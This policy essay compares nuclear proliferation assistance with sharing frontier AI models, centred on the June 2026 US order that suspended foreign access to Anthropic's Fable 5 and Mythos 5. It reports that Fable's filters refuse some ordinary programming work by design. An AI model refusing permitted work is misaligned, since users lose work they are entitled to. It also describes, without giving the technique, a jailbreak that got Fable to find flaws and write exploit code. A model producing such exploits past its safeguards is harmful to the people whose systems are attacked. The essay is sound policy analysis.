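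Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* argues that states help others get the bomb for strategic reasons, rather than because they need the money, which is the common explanation. A nuclear-armed neighbour threatens a powerful state more than a weak one, because the powerful state loses some of its freedom to intervene. Kroenig finds that states are more likely to give sensitive assistance when they are weak relative to the recipient, share an enemy with it, and are less vulnerable to pressure from a superpower. For example, the Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

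Some recipients later became suppliers. China received Soviet help from 1958 to 1960 and tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan and the scientist A. Q. Khan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union had no control over who eventually benefited from the knowledge it gave China.

### Power reactors and political pressure

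Miller studies a narrower form of civilian help than Fuhrmann does, comparing countries that had a power reactor in operation or under construction with countries that did not. By 2009, 28 countries with such a reactor had never pursued nuclear weapons. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the chance was higher for countries with a reactor, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent.

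Neither difference is statistically significant, and both rest on very few cases. The 0.17 percent is a single start in 592 country-years. Countries with nuclear power also tend to be more industrialised, which helps them build weapons. After Miller accounts for income and industry, countries with a reactor operating or under construction have 40 percent higher odds of starting a programme, but this difference could also easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raises the odds about sevenfold. These results are good evidence against a very large effect of nuclear power, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

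Nuclear power also did not clearly help the states that tried to build weapons. Four of the nine with a power programme succeeded (44 percent), as did three of the eight without one (38 percent). These figures count North Korea, whose power reactors were never finished, as having had no programme. If it is counted as having had one, the rates become 50 percent and 29 percent.

Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts attention and creates dependence. American intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of their declassified assessments of countries with power programmes, compared with 52 percent for countries without them. But they overestimated weapons programmes much more often in countries with nuclear power, so their assessments of those countries were no more accurate overall. Among states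 seeking a bomb, the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons more than three times as often on those with a power programme.

These sanctions were a serious threat because the countries depended on foreign fuel. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan to stop its weapons work, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting wanted to comply because they expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada, and both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Fear of losing American military protection and aid also played a large part.

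Pressure failed when the United States had other priorities. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb, so they had little reason to stop. The threat of a cut-off in the repeated game had the same two weaknesses, since a state might expect the cut-off to be waived, or to continue even if it complied.

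Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as help:

| Study | What counts as help | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Any civilian cooperation agreement | Raises the risk that a state will start a weapons programme and that it will succeed |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing | Raises the risk of acquiring weapons about eightfold |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Raises the risk of pursuing weapons |
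| Miller | A power reactor in operation or under construction | No clear effect on starting a programme or succeeding |

These findings can all be true. The reactor Canada supplied to India was a research reactor, a type Miller's measure leaves out. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor, so they could gain knowledge without the dependence on foreign fuel that restrained Taiwan. The evidence that sensitive help is dangerous is stronger than the evidence that all civilian help is.

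### States that already wanted a bomb

All these studies have to account for selection, the possibility that states receiving help already differed from other states. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, so recipients may be more likely to seek weapons even if the help did not cause them to.

Civilian nuclear help can seem to raise the risk of a weapons programme even when it has no effect. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and that all 10 will start a programme whether or not anyone helps them. Eight of these 10 seek and receive civilian help, as do 22 of the other 90. Then 27 percent of the countries that receive help start a programme, about nine times the 3 percent among the rest.

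Fuhrmann's dissertation finds that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. This is almost the reverse of what the NPT promised. Suppliers seem to have used civilian aid mostly to strengthen their allies and their enemies' enemies, which often have dangerous neighbours and their own reasons to want a bomb.

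How suppliers choose recipients can also hide a real effect. If suppliers refuse the countries they trust least, those that receive help will be safer than average, and the help will look less harmful than it is. Miller considers this possibility but finds few examples. For instance, the United States tried to stop power reactors in Libya and Iran and succeeded only in Libya.

To deal with selection, Kroenig matches each country that received sensitive assistance with one that did not but was similar in income, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. With matching, the estimated increase in risk rises from 711 percent to more than 1,200 percent, which counts against the idea that these differences produced the original result. But researchers can match countries only on what they can measure, and they can't measure a government's secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann's result is more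 exposed to this problem, because a civilian agreement is an easy first step for a government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb. Selection matters less to a provider deciding whether to give sensitive assistance, because a state that secretly wants a bomb shouldn't get a weapon design or a reprocessing plant.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between ordinary and sensitive help also applies to AI. Weapon designs and enrichment plants let a state make its own bombs, much as training methods and large numbers of chips might let it make its own frontier models. A finished application for a clinic would do much less to help it build them. The nuclear cases also suggest that providers should expect some recipients to pass on what they learn, as China and Pakistan did. Refusing to help does not always keep a provider safe. Israel and North Korea pursued weapons without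 civilian power programmes, and American intelligence was slow to recognise how far they had got.

Nuclear weapons technology is much easier to safeguard than AI, because a bomb requires scarce material that inspectors can weigh, seal and compare with records, while a model's weights can be copied. Chips are more like nuclear material, since inspectors can count them. But a count doesn't show what the chips are doing, and the same chip can run a tax office's software or help plan a cyberattack.

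The line between civilian and military use is also clearer for nuclear material than for AI. An inspector can measure whether a country has enriched uranium to 3 percent or to 90 percent. No similar measurement exists for a model that finds flaws in software, because defenders and attackers want the same ability. Other nuclear goods are harder to classify than uranium. Machines that break up kidney stones use a precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several of these machines and ordered 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but Iraq never received the spare switches. For much of AI, a provider would have to rely on similar clues, such as an order far larger than the stated purpose requires.

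Nuclear suppliers were also few enough to coordinate. When Miller wrote, 12 countries made fuel for the most common type of power reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Advanced chips come from similarly few suppliers, but a single developer can make a model available to everyone by publishing its weights. Even in the nuclear trade, competition weakened American leverage. By 2017 American companies had won only four of the 60 reactor projects under construction worldwide. Miller advised Washington not to insist that customers publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because they could buy from Russia without making that promise.

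Finally, nuclear programmes took long enough for outsiders to react. China held its first test about six years after Soviet help began, and Israel had its first weapon about eight years after French help began. Someone with access to a capable AI model can misuse it the same day. AI misuse also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which shows that a state has built a weapon, so researchers may never have a comparable list of cases for measuring the effect of sharing AI.

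## Conditions on access and the fear of being cut off

A provider can attach conditions to what it shares. It can keep the model on its own computers, license chip shipments, inspect the data centers that house the chips, check where the chips are, release new models in stages, or supply only countries whose safety rules pass a test. Each condition reduces a particular danger and places some burden on the recipient. The provider's strongest protection is the power to cut off supply, and in June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could use that power.

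### Keeping the model at home

Hosted access mainly protects the weights from theft and seizure, and it lets the provider filter requests. In Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, smaller AI systems called classifiers check what passes between the user and the model and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material.

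Because of this safety margin, the model refuses some of the recipient's ordinary programming work. Fable's customers also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A hospital that can't lawfully store patient records abroad might be unable to use the model.

Hosting fails when someone jailbreaks the model, and Anthropic doubts that any provider can prevent this completely. Hosting also can't stop someone from training another model on the answers that the filters allow.

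### Licences, inspections and location checks

An export licence requires the seller to name the buyer and the purpose before the chips are shipped. In an end-use check, officials visit afterwards to see whether the buyer told the truth. Both reduce diversion, and the main burden on the recipient is delay. If a data centre has cost $1 billion to build and its owner borrows at 8 percent, waiting six months for chips costs $40 million in interest. Smugglers can still get around licensing with front companies and deceive inspectors with dummy servers, as prosecutors have alleged in the smuggling cases.

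Licences are poorly suited to hosted models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that requests can reach a model through sales platforms, internal tools and automated agents. A company may not know which of its systems use a restricted model, or which employees are sending requests through those systems.

Security standards for data centres, such as vetted staff, encrypted storage and restricted network connections, protect weights and chips from spies and thieves. Much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the site. If security costs $20 million a year, it adds $200 a year per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $20,000 at a site with 1,000. Strict standards therefore suit the Gulf states much better than Kenya, which might do better to rent space in a secure data centre elsewhere. No standard protects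 a site from the host government, which can order the guards to let its agents in.

A location check shows whether a chip has left the country. It works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

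These checks are cheap, but the recipient has to trust that the provider can't use the same mechanism to spy on the chip or turn it off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied building any. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip, so the provider has to treat a missed check as a warning, even though a power cut could also cause one. And even when the location is correct, the provider can't tell from it who is renting the chip remotely.

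### Staged release and certification

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and widens access as it learns about the risks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, traces the practice to OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. Staged release limits the harm from flaws the developer has not yet found, but everyone outside the first group has to wait, including defenders who need the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

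Testing before release can't find every flaw. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. A day after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker claimed on X to have beaten them, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Certification would make access depend on how well a country regulates AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly assesses other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from a country that fails can't add flights to the United States. India failed in January 2014 and regained its rating in April 2015. Certifying AI regulators could reduce the danger from careless operators and unreported accidents, but a poor recipient would have to hire inspectors and adopt rules that other countries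 had largely written.

Certification works badly when recipients can't see the standard. India could correct the faults in its aviation system because it knew what they were. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and how a country can appeal. It contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which specifies when officials may demand access to a model, with an American executive order of June 2026 that relies on a classified threshold.

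### Conditions by formula

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, set conditions by formula. It put countries into three tiers:

- The United States' 18 closest partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including India, Singapore, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE, faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips each from 2025 to 2027.
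- Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could buy practically none.

A country in the middle tier could roughly double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security standards could get a separate, much larger allowance. American cloud companies could build in the middle tier under a general authorisation, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single country elsewhere. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but not those of open models.

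A small exemption mattered most to poorer states. It let a buyer in the middle tier order up to about 1,700 H100-class chips a year without political connections in Washington and without the chips counting toward its country's cap. That many chips would be enough for a sizeable university or government cluster.

The caps did not vary with population. India and Qatar had the same cap, which allowed one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 60 in Qatar. Poland and Switzerland were also in the middle tier, though neither had done anything to suggest that it would smuggle chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls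 Directive"*.

Country-by-country deals have since replaced the formula. If each of the 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company has the computing power of five H100s, that company alone will get ten times the basic cap. In a deal, the exporting state can ask a rich state for investment and inspections that it would not have obtained through any formula. But a small state can't tell in advance what it would have to offer, and it may never get a meeting. Large clusters are dangerous enough to justify individual negotiation, but a published allowance is fairer and less work for both sides when a university wants 500 chips.

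### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer, and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the order.

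Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about it. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency said it thought users could remove Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

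On Friday 12 June the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

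Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique that Amazon reported more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department can still restrict access again when it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Foreign access to Mythos also remained limited. Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that in early July only the original Glasswing members could use it, and India was still asking to join.

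### The argument over the order

A Trump administration official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic's models were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials say in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

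Anthropic disputes almost all of this. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details. Anthropic also tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law with clear and fair procedures.

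If Anthropic's tests are right, the order prevented almost none of the harm in Amazon's report, because a foreign attacker could have used another model. The think tank R Street similarly objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. But officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the technique might unlock, and they could hardly settle that in an afternoon. This could justify a short pause. It is a weaker justification for a pause of 18 days, or for an order that barred a British hospital but not an American one, which lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart.

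The legal basis is also unclear because the government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad. Foreign users could not read the order, learn what would end it, or do anything to end it sooner.

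### The reaction abroad

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised its response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). He pleaded for continued access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports a milder response from Carney, who said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify.

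G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Their joint statement promised closer coordination and studies of AI's effects on finance and jobs, but these measures would not have restored service to anyone who had lost it.

India had more at stake than most countries because it is Anthropic's second-largest market. Within two days of the shutdown, Indian commentators were calling for a fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) and for wider use of open models, including Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). The head of Sarvam, an Indian AI developer, warned against mistaking access for ownership. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the shutdown had just shown that access can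 be withdrawn.

The Indian government kept asking for Mythos while testing its critical software with other models. S. Krishnan, a senior official at the IT ministry, estimated that these models were 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. He also encouraged departments to spend at least 15 percent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

There is much less evidence about Africa. Kenya was a guest at some of the G7 discussions, but public accounts of the summit focus on Europe and Canada. RUSI expects restrictions like the June order to make developing countries more reluctant to rely on closed American models, and notes that Huawei already markets DeepSeek to African customers. Kenya joined China's new AI organisation in July, but China had proposed it a year earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that the shutdown influenced Kenya. The immediate loss to most African governments was probably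 small, because few had built anything on a model that was three days old.

### What has changed since

Much of the spending that newspapers linked to the shutdown began before it. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* lists government support totalling about ₹21.9 billion, or roughly $220 million, almost half of it for BharatGen, a group of institutions led by IIT Bombay. But the government's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*, from Digital India, had already announced 12 companies building AI models at a time when a national model was expected by the end of 2025.

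India's programme has kept growing. By August the government was backing 20 models and had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time for 237 projects (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). That equals about 1,060 chips running for a year, too little to replace a frontier model. Two Indian models came out in November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). The shutdown made this programme easier to defend but was probably not the reason it began.

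The same is true elsewhere. In the first days of June, the European Commission proposed its "tech sovereignty" measures and Canada proposed its plan for middle powers to develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Meanwhile, governments kept making deals with the United States. The EU and several European states joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the controls were still in force. Qatar, the Philippines and Malaysia announced American technology deals in November.

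An executive at the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments did this, but the prediction fits what has happened so far, since American models are easier to replace than American chips.

Businesses may therefore have changed more than governments. Gupta reports that Indian companies were increasingly considering the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run on computers in India. A company that switches has to test the new model, retrain it and sometimes get a regulator's approval, so it is unlikely to switch back quickly. American firms hoped the difficulty of switching would keep their customers, but it could then keep those customers with competitors. It is unclear how many companies did more than consider switching.

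### How the power to cut off weakens itself

A single cut-off can be enough to make a recipient pay for a fallback. Suppose a ministry would lose $100 million if its main AI service disappeared, but could limit the loss to $35 million by keeping an open-weight model ready for $3 million a year. The fallback would save $65 million in a cut-off, so it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of one is above 3/65, or about 4.6 percent. A ministry that raised its estimate from 1 percent before June to 10 percent afterwards would now pay for it.

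The most the ministry would concede to avoid a cut-off then falls from $100 million to $35 million, which weakens the provider's threat by almost two-thirds. The provider can't easily reverse this by behaving well, because by the time the ministry feels safe again, it has already trained its staff and adapted its software, and keeping the fallback may cost very little. In the repeated game, a recipient with a fallback was also harder to hold to its promises.

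Giving up the power to withdraw access would be a poor solution, because the provider would have to keep serving an armed group that used its model to design missiles. But recipients have little to fear from a provider that cuts off only users who break known rules. When Anthropic bans an account for building weapons, a clinic in Kenya has no reason to look for another supplier. The June order was frightening because users could lose access even if they had followed the rules. The most useful remedies therefore limit when and how access can be cut off, while leaving the provider able to act against misuse.

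### Notice and reasons

The simplest remedy is a notice period before access is cut off. With 90 days' warning, a hospital could test a replacement and move its records. Notice would also protect recipients from threats made during a trade dispute, because the government making them would have 90 days to reconsider.

Giving 90 days' notice before suspending access is dangerous if someone is already using a jailbreak to attack banks. A user who was distilling the model, or training another model on its answers, would spend the 90 days collecting them. An agreement would therefore need an exception for emergencies, but a government could call anything an emergency. The agreement could limit the exception by defining an emergency in advance, or by having an emergency suspension expire after, say, 14 days unless officials publish reasons for renewing it.

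Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help with the definition. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

The technique in Amazon's report would, by Anthropic's account, score very low on the first point because other models could do the same. The companies that wrote the scale would benefit from low scores, so an independent body should assign them. The government and Anthropic would still have disagreed in June, but they could have tested who was right.

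A company can also promise to resist in court, as Microsoft has told its European customers it would if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. Such a promise makes an order politically harder to issue, but courts can be slow, and the June controls lasted only 18 days. A change in American law would protect customers more. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning. Published criteria for suspensions and a right of appeal would help foreign customers too, even if Congress wrote them for American companies.

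### Treaties and trusted partners

A treaty could make continued access a legal right, but the right in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop suppliers from refusing to sell enrichment plants. Governments also rarely give up their freedom to act on national security, and a treaty with a broad security exception would have permitted the June order. A treaty could more realistically guarantee a procedure, with written reasons, an arbitrator, and compensation for customers who had kept the rules. Compensation is especially useful because it lets a provider act in a real emergency while making it pay for part of the losses that its customers now bear.

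Two Indian experts quoted by Gupta would settle for clear tiers. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, wants India to get the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent "trusted partner" scheme. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, fears that case-by-case approval will make access a bargaining chip. Published tiers would help a country plan, but they don't guarantee it favorable treatment, since the diffusion rule had published tiers and put India in the one with caps.

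A trusted-partner scheme for the G7 would do even less for poorer states. It would protect the countries best able to pay for alternatives and formally give everyone else lower priority. A fairer version would let any country qualify by meeting published security rules, and would guarantee all others uninterrupted access to older models. Older models already compete with open-weight ones, so Washington would give up little by promising not to cut off access to them.

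### Local copies

Local hosting keeps data in the country and protects the recipient if an undersea cable breaks, but it protects much less against a legal order. The June order applied to people by nationality, so moving the server to Manila would not have let Filipinos use Fable. An American operator there would also have had to obey the order. Only a recipient that holds the weights and runs them itself can keep using the model after such an order, and the provider then loses control of the weights.

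One possible compromise is for the recipient to store an encrypted copy of an older model, with an independent custodian who would release the key if the provider cut off service without an agreed reason. The main advantage over downloading an unfamiliar open model is that the recipient's software would keep working with a model its staff already knew. But the recipient would need to keep chips available to run the copy, and the custodian would have to be willing to release the key against Washington's wishes. Someone might also steal the weights, so a provider should offer this only for models whose abilities are already widely available.

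### Joint institutions

At the G7, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards and assess risks impartially. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to write common rules, but the meeting ended without a binding result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman's forum could have given other governments a second opinion on Amazon's report. Neither the forum nor the coalition would have kept the service running, because the United States could still have shut it off.

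Canada's plan for an alternative built by middle powers would give its members that control. Carney says sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Matching the quality of the leading models would be difficult, though, and a model two years behind may be good enough for a tax office but useless against attackers who have the latest one. The members would also depend on American chips, at least at first.

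Joint ownership does not guarantee access either. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and held an indirect stake of about 10 percent. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its contracts. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France, where the plant was located, refused despite Iran's stake. Iranian officials have cited the refusal ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

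The International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a better model. Since 2019 it has held enough low-enriched uranium for one large reactor. A state that has kept its safeguards agreement can buy from the bank if its usual supply fails for political reasons. The agency owns the uranium, so no single supplier can veto a sale, and the reserve is too small to support a weapons programme.

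An AI reserve on the same lines could be a jointly owned data centre running a recent model for states that had lost their service through no fault of their own. If ten states owned it and a suspension needed seven votes, no single government could switch it off. The United States could still refuse to sell it new chips, but those already installed would keep working for several years, in effect giving members a notice period that Washington could not shorten. Members would have to pay for a data centre that might stand partly idle, and rich members would have to cover the poorest states' share. They would also need a developer willing to license a good model on these terms, unless they used an open one.
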